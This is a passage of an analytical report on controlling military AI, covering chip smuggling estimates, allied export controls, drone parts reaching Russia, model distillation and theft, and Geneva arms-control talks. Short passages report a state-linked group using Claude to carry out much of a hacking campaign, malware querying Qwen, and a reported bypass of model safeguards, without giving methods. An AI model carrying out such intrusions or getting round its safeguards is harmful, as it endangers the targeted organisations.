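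Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the trade in diverted chips in two ways. One starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains, as described in indictments and news investigations. The other starts with sellers inside China and how much each sells. The combined median estimate is 660,000 "H100 equivalents" by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch also compares its results with an estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

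| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Total through 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are less independent than they seem. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about how many sellers there are and how much they sell, so all three could share an error.

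Epoch's supply-chain estimate also depends heavily on two companies, which account for almost 90% of the about 282,000 H100 equivalents in public allegations. American prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, though the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

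The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. The total equals the number of confirmed chips divided by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged chips really reached China. The total would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch considers this whole range plausible. Its median estimate of 25% draws partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

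Allied governments could narrow this range by comparing their secret records. Suppose one ally's customs officers know of 40 smuggled shipments, another's intelligence service knows of 30, and 12 shipments are on both lists. The intelligence service has found 30% of the shipments that the customs officers know about. If it has also found 30% of the rest, there were about 100 shipments in all (40 × 30 / 12). Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if both allies tend to detect the same careless smugglers, but it would still be better than one based on a detection rate for tax evasion.

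### The Senate hearing

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that Huang and the company had long denied this. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, and that Nvidia later found Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

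The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since Nvidia had strong reasons to deny it, but Huang gave the senators no estimate of its size. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and the Justice Department is still investigating. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The smuggling estimates leave out such rentals, so they understate how much controlled computing power Chinese companies can use.

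Smugglers can fool inspectors. Gregory Allen told a House committee that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before inspectors arrived. Enforcement is also short of money. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget from just three reported cases.

### Washington and The Hague

The United States is considering forcing its allies to tighten their controls. A bill called the MATCH Act would give countries with large chip industries, including the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to bring their rules on China into line with American ones. If they didn't, the United States would restrict their equipment makers directly. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

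The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far" and that "we will not simply be told what to do". If it passes, the Dutch government plans to ask the United States not to enforce it. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) adds that the Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also objected. The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has an interest in publicizing disputes among allies, but its account fits what Sjoerdsma said in public.

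The Dutch can reasonably complain that the United States allows Nvidia to sell some H200s to China while asking ASML to give up sales there. The best American answer is that a chip helps China only until it wears out, whereas an ASML machine lets China make its own chips for years. That is a good reason to be stricter about machines, but it doesn't explain why only ASML's shareholders should bear the cost.

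Congress may make the American side of the bargain stricter. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that lawmakers agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. H200s would remain available case by case. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, with three chip measures in it, on 8 December.

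### Parts for AI-guided drones

An AI-guided drone needs far less computing power than a large language model. A computer about the size of a credit card can guide the drone once jamming cuts its radio link. Nvidia sells a suitable kit, the Jetson Orin Nano, to students and robot builders for $249.

The United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan keep a common high-priority list of 50 kinds of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. They identify each by its customs code and rank them in tiers, with processors, memory chips and similar circuits at the top. Companies should check buyers of these goods with particular care, and EU exporters must normally forbid resale to Russia in their contracts.

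Ukrainian investigators take captured drones apart to find out how well joint denial works. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and choose targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, so the module probably came through a reseller.

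*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, examined about 2,800 foreign parts from Russian weapons of all kinds. Companies based in countries that restrict trade with Russia made 95% of them, and American companies alone made 72%. The study also found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10% below their pre-war level. Many of the parts came through China and Hong Kong.

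Such findings show that parts reach Russia, but not how many AI-guided drones it builds. The drones that investigators recover aren't a random sample, because one that hits its target leaves little to examine. Totals can also look more precise than they are. In October 2025 President Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had launched in one night contained more than 100,000 foreign parts. Nobody could have taken all of them apart, so the total must be extrapolated from parts found in weapons captured earlier. Customs data are limited too, because one code can cover the processors in both drones and washing machines.

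Prices are better evidence that the controls have some effect. Heli Simola of the Bank of Finland compared the prices of controlled goods that China exported to Russia with the prices of the same goods exported elsewhere. Between 2021 and 2024, prices rose by an average of 87% for Russia and 9% for other buyers. If Russia's prices would otherwise have risen by 9% too, the controls made these goods about 72% more expensive (1.87 / 1.09 ≈ 1.72). At that rate, a $249 computer would cost about $430. The increase hardly matters for a drone that may destroy a tank worth millions, but higher prices across hundreds of kinds of parts and machine tools could still strain a factory's budget.

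### Copying, stealing and downloading models

A rival can also copy a model without buying the chips its developer used. In distillation, a company sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many could have looked like ordinary busy customers.

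Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in this story. Its figures don't show how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. But the White House described similar campaigns in April. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* explains that President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, directs officials to help willing companies protect their models. If one American company blocks a suspicious customer without warning others, the customer can move to a competitor or to a French or British developer, so companies in different allied countries need to warn each other.

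Theft is rarer but could give a rival more. A thief who copies the file containing a model's weights can run the model indefinitely without the developer knowing. Employees are one risk. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese start-ups. BIS's control on exporting weights would have done little to stop theft or distillation, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement and distillation needs only a model's answers.

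Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, so adversaries don't have to steal them. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and answering questions about operations. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to take the model back. Days after the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama for military purposes, and it extended this permission to the other Five Eyes countries.

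Allies would gain little now by persuading American developers to stop publishing model weights. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cyber security at six to seven months.

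A lead of a few months is valuable only if allies use it. Suppose a new closed model finds flaws in allied software, and allies repair half of the remaining flaws every h months. When an adversary gets a model just as good, L months later, the share of flaws still open is

2^(−L/h)

If allies take two months to repair half of the flaws, 35% remain open after a three-month lead and 11% after a lead of six and a half months. If they take six months to repair half, 71% and 47% remain open. Faster repairs may therefore protect allies as much as a longer lead would, and adversaries cannot get around them by smuggling.

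The United States has also tried to restrict finished models. According to the American Action Forum, by July 2026 the Trump administration had limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber abilities and a reported way to bypass their safeguards. If such a restriction includes allies, it delays the people who repair allied software during the months when a lead over adversaries is most useful.

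### AI in intrusions and propaganda

Adversaries also use allied companies' models through ordinary accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude's reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

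OpenAI's reports describe less dramatic cases. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, including scammers and propagandists, and found that most were using AI to do familiar things faster. Closing their accounts slowed these groups somewhat, but a patient group can open new accounts or switch to an open model.

Google reported in November 2025 that hackers from Russian military intelligence had targeted Ukraine with malicious software that used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to write its commands during the attack. The software sent its requests to Qwen through an American website that hosts models. The website could block those requests, but nobody could if the hackers ran Qwen on their own computers.

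Company reports are therefore a poor guide to how much AI-enabled hacking there is. A company can examine its own customers' conversations but not those on a competitor's service or on a private server. A rise in published cases might mean that hackers are using AI more, or only that the company has hired more investigators. The reports are much better at showing what methods a particular group used, which is the information other defenders need.

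Governments also share what their own agencies know. In July 2024 American, Canadian and Dutch agencies jointly described Meliorator, a program that people linked to Russian state media had used to create fake personas in bulk. American investigators identified 968 of its accounts on X, and the company suspended those still active. The Five Eyes agencies issued a broader warning in June 2026. A joint advisory can let a small company in New Zealand use what an American agency learned from an attack in Texas, at almost no extra cost. But the agencies don't publish figures on how many readers act on their advice, or how quickly.

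In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered a strategy for engaging allies on threats from foreign AI, but none seems to have become public by early December. To be useful, it would need to settle practical matters, such as whether an American company that notices an attack on a Dutch ministry should tell the Dutch directly, and how much information allies may pass on to their own companies. A strategy that only asked allies to avoid Chinese models would do little about hackers who already have them.

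### Do the controls slow anyone down?

The case for export controls doesn't depend on stopping every chip. David Feith argued in Senate testimony in June 2026 that the controls are important for keeping America's technological and military advantages. Some of the best evidence comes from CNAS, which found that of 22 notable AI models developed only in China by 2025, just two were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese companies probably wouldn't have paid smugglers for Nvidia chips if they could have bought equally good ones at home. Epoch's figures also imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips.

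Chip controls probably limit work that needs many copies of a model more than work that needs only one. A government might need one copy to draft a war plan, but a hundred thousand running at once to search thousands of networks for flaws. The small gap in benchmark scores between Chinese and American models is compatible with this, because benchmarks measure the best model a company can build, not how many copies it can run.

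Critics can point to leaks, costs and resentment. A New York Fed study cited by the Asia Society found significant costs for the American companies whose technology the controls are supposed to protect. According to the Carnegie Endowment, foreign governments are wary of a bill in Congress that would give American officials wide powers over cloud services. The controls also encourage China to replace foreign suppliers. After the United States lifted its 2025 ban on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip.

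The Cold War offers some support to both sides. Through a joint committee called CoCom, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced goods to the Soviet bloc. American Action Forum concludes that CoCom delayed the Soviets and their partners in acquiring the technology but didn't prevent them from getting it. Delay may be very valuable if allies use the time well, though CoCom's members had the advantage of an agreed list of restricted goods.

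On present evidence, the case for joint controls is strongest for chipmaking machines, which are huge, need regular servicing and come from few companies. The case is reasonable for AI chips in large numbers, which are costly but clearly possible to smuggle. Controls can raise the price of drone computers and perhaps delay some production, but denial won't work because Russia needs so few of them and so many shops sell them. Open models are already beyond any control.

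### What would have happened without controls?

Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had if the United States had never restricted chips. Trade data describe only the computing power China has, so they cannot by themselves measure the effect of the controls, which is the difference between the two.

The estimated effect of export controls depends heavily on how much computing power China would have had without them, as a rough calculation shows. At the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100 equivalents out of a world total of about 22 million, by Epoch's median estimates. If it would have had 20% of the world total without controls, or 4.4 million, the controls cut its computing power by more than half. But if the Chinese government would have limited imports anyway to help Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, China might have had only 10%, or 2.2 million,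 and the controls cut its computing power by just 9%. The trade data are consistent with both scenarios. Some of Huawei's chips may also exist only because of the controls, so even the domestic part of the 2 million is hard to interpret.

The American ban on Nvidia's H20 chips in April 2025 gives some indication of how far smuggling replaces legal sales. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s since their introduction in 2024, or roughly $4 billion a quarter. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips during the three months or so of the ban. Smuggling therefore replaced about a quarter of the lost sales by value if the reporters found the whole trade, but nearly all of them if they found only a quarter of it, in which case the ban mainly moved money from Nvidia to smugglers.

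Buyers also react before a rule takes effect. Chinese factories rushed to buy Dutch machines before the controls tightened, and in early 2024 China accounted for almost half of ASML's sales of new machines. An analyst who looked only at customs records for those months might conclude that the controls had failed completely. By the following year the factories had all the machines they needed, so imports would have fallen anyway, but the analyst might credit the controls.

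## Diplomatic records: what allies have promised other states

Allies can't keep every chip and drone part from their adversaries, so they have also tried to agree with other states on how everyone should use military AI. They have signed declarations, voted on UN resolutions and spent more than ten years talking in Geneva. Counting signatures and votes is much easier than finding out whether they have changed any army's behaviour.

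### The Political Declaration

The United States presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that autumn. The Declaration is not legally binding. It lists ten measures, lettered A to J, for all kinds of military AI.

Measure J deals most directly with accidental use. It calls for safeguards such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Other measures address causes that investigators identified in the Patriot shootdowns. Under these measures, states should define what each system is for, test it throughout its life, and train its users to know its limits and resist automation bias. If a system keeps learning after deployment, states should monitor whether its safety features still work.

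Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* how the Pentagon understood the declaration, which Steene helped to develop. The measures cover payroll software as well as weapons, so the strictness of safeguards should match the seriousness of the possible failure. Their example of a safeguard under measure J is a system that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if it goes off course, which software can do faster than a person. The drafters evidently didn't assume that safety always requires more human control.

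Steene and Jenks also say that measure F, on transparency, covers only a state's own defence staff. An endorser whose software sends data to a partner's battery has therefore promised to let its own staff audit that software, but not the partner's staff. None of the ten measures covers what a government should tell other states after one of its systems fires by mistake.

The Declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, 54 by the following March and 58 by late 2024. In March 2024, the State Department hosted 161 people from 60 countries. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the endorsers planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

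Washington seems to have stopped running the process when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That is only one source, but there is no public sign of a later plenary or of the other four chairs continuing without the United States. The Declaration still stands, and the United States doesn't appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, but nobody seems to be following up on the promises in it.

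### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea led a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding document for states to endorse. The table combines counts from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) and the endorser list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which the Spanish government publishes.

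| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, 40 three weeks later, then 45 | No | No |

The A Coruña document contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States also agreed to share information about how they oversee these systems, but only "where consistent with national security".

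The 45 endorsers include 24 of NATO's 32 members. The eight members that did not endorse are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Two of the three AUKUS countries, Australia and Britain, endorsed. New Zealand did not, so only three of the Five Eyes countries are endorsers.

One reason delegates gave for the low number, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, was that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. President Trump had recently been pressing Denmark over Greenland. Poland and the Baltic states may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington because they rely heavily on American forces to deter Russia. But Finland, Norway and Romania also border Russia or Ukraine, and they signed, as did Japan and South Korea, which depend on American protection at least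 as much.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries don't. This fear probably wasn't the main reason some countries didn't sign, because it should have made the countries in most danger the most reluctant, and Ukraine signed while at war with Russia.

Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. That may be true of some governments, but it doesn't explain the Baltic states very well, because they had already endorsed the Political Declaration, promising to implement ten measures and publish information about doing so. Endorsing the A Coruña text would have added little to those commitments, but the politics around it had changed since then.

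RSIS, a research school in Singapore, attributes the drop in signatures partly to a delay, since the organisers had planned the summit for 2025. It rejects the idea that a parallel UN process drew support away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves. Ten governments signed after the summit because of slow paperwork, so the figure of 35 in most headlines overstated the drop.

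The simplest explanation, and perhaps the most plausible, is that the United States promoted the first two summits but not the third, so many governments had one less reason to sign. But the delay, the Greenland dispute and the American withdrawal all came within about a year, and one summit isn't enough to separate their effects.

A count of signatures also gives every state the same weight, although Iceland, which signed, has no army, and the United States, which did not, has more military AI than any of the 45 endorsers. A government may also accept the content without signing. For example, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets out requirements for senior reviews and realistic testing in more detail than the A Coruña principles do. To learn anything about safety from the list, researchers would have to compare what each country's forces did before and after signing.

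### Geneva: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, but they could produce binding law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. Even if each party independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would pass only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28).

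In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair wrote a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is part of the campaign for a treaty, but it bases its count on governments' public statements.

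The experts' last session ended on 4 September 2026 with a consensus on the elements, although agreement had looked doubtful that day. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States had also formally asked at least six countries to support its position. One diplomat took this as a sign that it was trying to reach an agreement, but a senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over the previous six months.

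NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft before states reached consensus on it. The 76 states had declared their support for earlier versions, so their statements should not be read as approval of the final text.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new protocol in 2027. Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions and relied on the experts' elements instead (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States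 proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text.

The parties met from 16 November to decide. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker on the last night. The majority had wanted to "negotiate" a "protocol", which would be binding. To win over Russia and the United States, it offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. they had been removed.

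The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. They will decide whether it is binding only after the experts have drafted it, according to Jurist. Løvold treats the result as a defeat; he publishes his newsletter through Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the agreement a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

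Campaigners are right that most states want a treaty, but governments that oppose one can correctly point out that few states have committed themselves to a particular text.

| What states did | How many |
|---|---|
| Voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026 | 163 |
| Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point | 130 |
| Supported negotiating a binding instrument, or were open to it, by the middle of the November conference | 98 |
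| Called the experts' text a good enough basis for negotiations | 76 |
| Formally proposed a mandate to negotiate | 7 |

The rows don't all cover the same group of states, since the UN has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties. Still, support falls as the commitment becomes more specific. A government can vote for a resolution in New York knowing that Russia or the United States will block a treaty in Geneva, so its vote may have no consequences for it.

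### Where the allies stand

The American position is the clearest because the United States set it out in a working paper dated 4 November, which Edwards (2026) summarises in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The United States argues that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also argues that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

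The point about updating is sound, since a treaty drafted in 2016 would probably have contained little about drones that recognise vehicles after jamming cuts their radio link. But the American record suggests that legal form is not Washington's only objection. In October 2025 the United States voted against a non-binding UN resolution on responsible military AI, although it had supported the previous year's version, which was also non-binding. It objected to what it called "a global governance regime", according to Just Security. Four months later it declined to endorse the A Coruña document, which was non-binding and was produced outside the UN.

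Britain has long held that existing law is sufficient, and has preferred shared good practice to a treaty. In 2023 it joined the United States, Poland, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. The articles would have prohibited weapons that cannot be used in compliance with existing humanitarian law, and set out measures to keep the use of other autonomous weapons within that law. But Britain endorsed the A Coruña principles and the United States did not, so the two governments no longer agree even on voluntary rules.

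France and Germany favour a two-tier approach, which they set out with five other European countries in a 2022 working paper. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. In practice, this may differ little from the draft articles, because a weapon completely outside human control would be hard to use lawfully. The disagreement is more about whether governments should name a forbidden category in advance or let military lawyers assess each weapon.

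Poland and the Baltic states are more cautious. All four abstained in December 2024 when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with 166 votes in favour. In March 2025 their defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and said that their forces needed the freedom to use new weapon systems. They were discussing mines, but the same reasoning would make them wary of limits on drones. Finland also left the mine treaty but still endorsed the A Coruña principles, perhaps only because the principles, unlike the treaty, are not binding.

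NATO has no common position in Geneva. Belgium co-sponsored the proposal for treaty negotiations, while Turkey, according to Le Poidevin, supports the American preference for something closer to guidelines, as do Russia and India. If Belgium ratifies a protocol and the United States doesn't, the two will have different legal duties in the same kill chain, as well as different authority thresholds. The American paper's warning about separate legal regimes therefore applies inside the alliance too, although the United States could also avoid that outcome by joining the protocol.

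### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France made a more specific promise in a 2022 paper for the conference that reviews the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

The word "informing" means the pledge covers more than the final decision. The three governments also promised to keep people involved in the critical steps that lead up to it, such as assessing a missile warning. But the pledge doesn't define "involvement", so an analyst who spends five seconds approving the software's output could count as involved.

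On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first such statement with the United States. It covers less than the three allies' pledge because it doesn't mention the information that leaders receive.

Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul summit's document. According to Just Security, China's main objection was to the language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, which was close to the wording of the allied pledge. China may have accepted the Lima statement because its scope was narrower. It may also have preferred dealing directly with the United States to signing a text that other governments had written. The distinction matters for drafting the next agreement, because the first explanation suggests a narrower text and the second suggests negotiating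 with fewer governments.

The American pledge formally remains in place after a change of government, although NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden guidance on the subject. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This wording applies more clearly to carrying out a decision than to providing the information behind it.

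Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept the same idea when others propose it. In 2025 Mexico introduced a UN resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the three that made the 2022 pledge. The A Coruña document also left out a recommendation by REAIM's own expert commission for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states don't want anyone setting conditions on their arsenals. They are willing to describe their own policy, but they don't want it to become an obligation that others can interpret.

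### Do promises that bind nobody change anything?

Supporters of non-binding promises argue that these promises have their main effect inside defence ministries. Steene and Jenks write that endorsing the Political Declaration commits a government to having its armed forces adopt and implement the measures. An official who wants money for testing can then cite a promise the minister has already made, and a procurement officer can copy the language into a contract. Allies may also find it easier to compare their training courses if the courses are based on the same list of measures.

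Critics answer that a government can abandon such a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, and the Declaration is their best example. The country that wrote it apparently stopped holding meetings within two years, without a vote or formal notice. States can also leave treaties, as the Baltic states, Finland and Poland did with the mine ban. But they had to announce their withdrawal, give their reasons and wait six months, which gave other governments warning.

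The Declaration probably changed little in the United States, even while Washington was running it, because much of it came from existing American policy. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles, and cite the reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the senior oversight that measure C requires. NATO members had adopted similar principles in 2021. Any effect the Declaration has had is more likely to be in countries that had no policy of their own and needed a model. Ghana, Kenya and Senegal all endorsed the A Coruña principles, and newer programmes may be easier to influence.

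There is little evidence that endorsing the Declaration has changed what governments do. Britain published detailed rules for its military AI in 2024, a year after it endorsed the Declaration, but it had been working on AI policy before the Declaration existed. To separate the effect of endorsement from what governments would have done anyway, researchers could compare countries that endorsed the Declaration before they had an AI policy with similar countries that never endorsed it.

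An easier test would be to ask all 58 endorsers of the Declaration for the "appropriate information" each promised to release about how it was implementing the measures, and to publish the replies. A government that can't produce a page about its testing or training probably hasn't done much. A government that can might still be exaggerating, but its allies could then ask about specific claims.

Non-binding promises seem worth making between allies, who can check on each other in joint exercises and have other reasons to cooperate. They do little to restrain a rival that expects to gain by breaking them. The best rules to agree on with rivals are therefore those that both sides would want to follow anyway.

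### An agreement about accidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). These are steps that make one state less likely to misread another, without limiting anyone's weapons. Their list includes talks between armed forces, shared standards for testing, areas where neither side would send autonomous systems, and marks that identify a vehicle as autonomous.

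Their most developed proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a naval accord that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other at dangerously close range, and several had collided. The accord required captains to keep clear of each other, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies also met every year to review incidents. Serious incidents became rarer, but relations between the two governments were also improving at the time, so the decline can't be attributed to the accord alone.

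The accord gave neither side a reason to hide its weapons, because neither had to give any up or let inspectors aboard. It therefore largely avoided the risk that inspections would reveal too much. Captains also had a personal interest in following it, because they were on the ships that might collide.

An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to fear a collision or answer the radio, so a new agreement would have to cover what the software does when another vessel comes close and whom the other side should call. Such an agreement could be more reliable than the naval accord in one respect, because engineers can program the boat to keep a minimum distance, while a young officer might go closer to show off. But two programs that each follow the rules can still respond to each other in ways that neither side has tested.

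Marking autonomous vehicles would address one cause of several friendly fire cases, which was crews taking silence as a sign of an enemy. If a boat broadcast that nobody was aboard, a crew would know not to expect an answer. An adversary might also learn from the broadcast that the boat was safe to attack. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The absence of a crew helped keep that crisis from growing, but it may also have made Iran more willing to fire.

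After an accident, the hardest part is getting the other side to believe that it was one. Let p be the probability the other side assigns to an accident before it hears anything, and q the chance that a government that fired on purpose would send the same message. If a government that fired by accident always sends the message, the probability afterwards is

p / [p + (1 − p)q]

Suppose the other side initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the launch was an accident. If 60% of deliberate attackers would also claim it was an accident, a phone call raises that probability to only 63%. If the call comes with data that only 10% of deliberate attackers could fake in time, the probability rises to 91%. A hotline is therefore much more useful if the two sides have agreed in advance on what evidence to send. That evidence could be limited to the launch time, the operator's last command and the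 time of the recall order, which would reveal little about how the software picks targets.

A crisis line also works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. China had cancelled several military talks the previous summer, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014, and they could extend these to uncrewed systems. But a government that cuts off contact in protest will do so when an accident is most likely to be mistaken for an attack. The annual meetings under the 1972 accord continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War, partly because naval officers ran them and kept them out of the news.

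## Technical studies: can compliance be checked?

A captain could see whether the other navy was keeping the 1972 accord, because cutting across another ship's bow happens in plain view. But an observer can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for an operator's command.

How much this matters depends on who is checking. If Norway tells its allies that its drones fire only on command, it wants to be believed, and it can share test records and invite a British engineer to a trial. The main risk is that Norway is mistaken. A rival may intend to cheat, and even an honest rival will worry that inspectors could learn something useful in a war, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman modelled. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but states could prohibit particular uses if they agreed exactly which ones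 and could check each other's compliance.

### What an inspector can see on a drone

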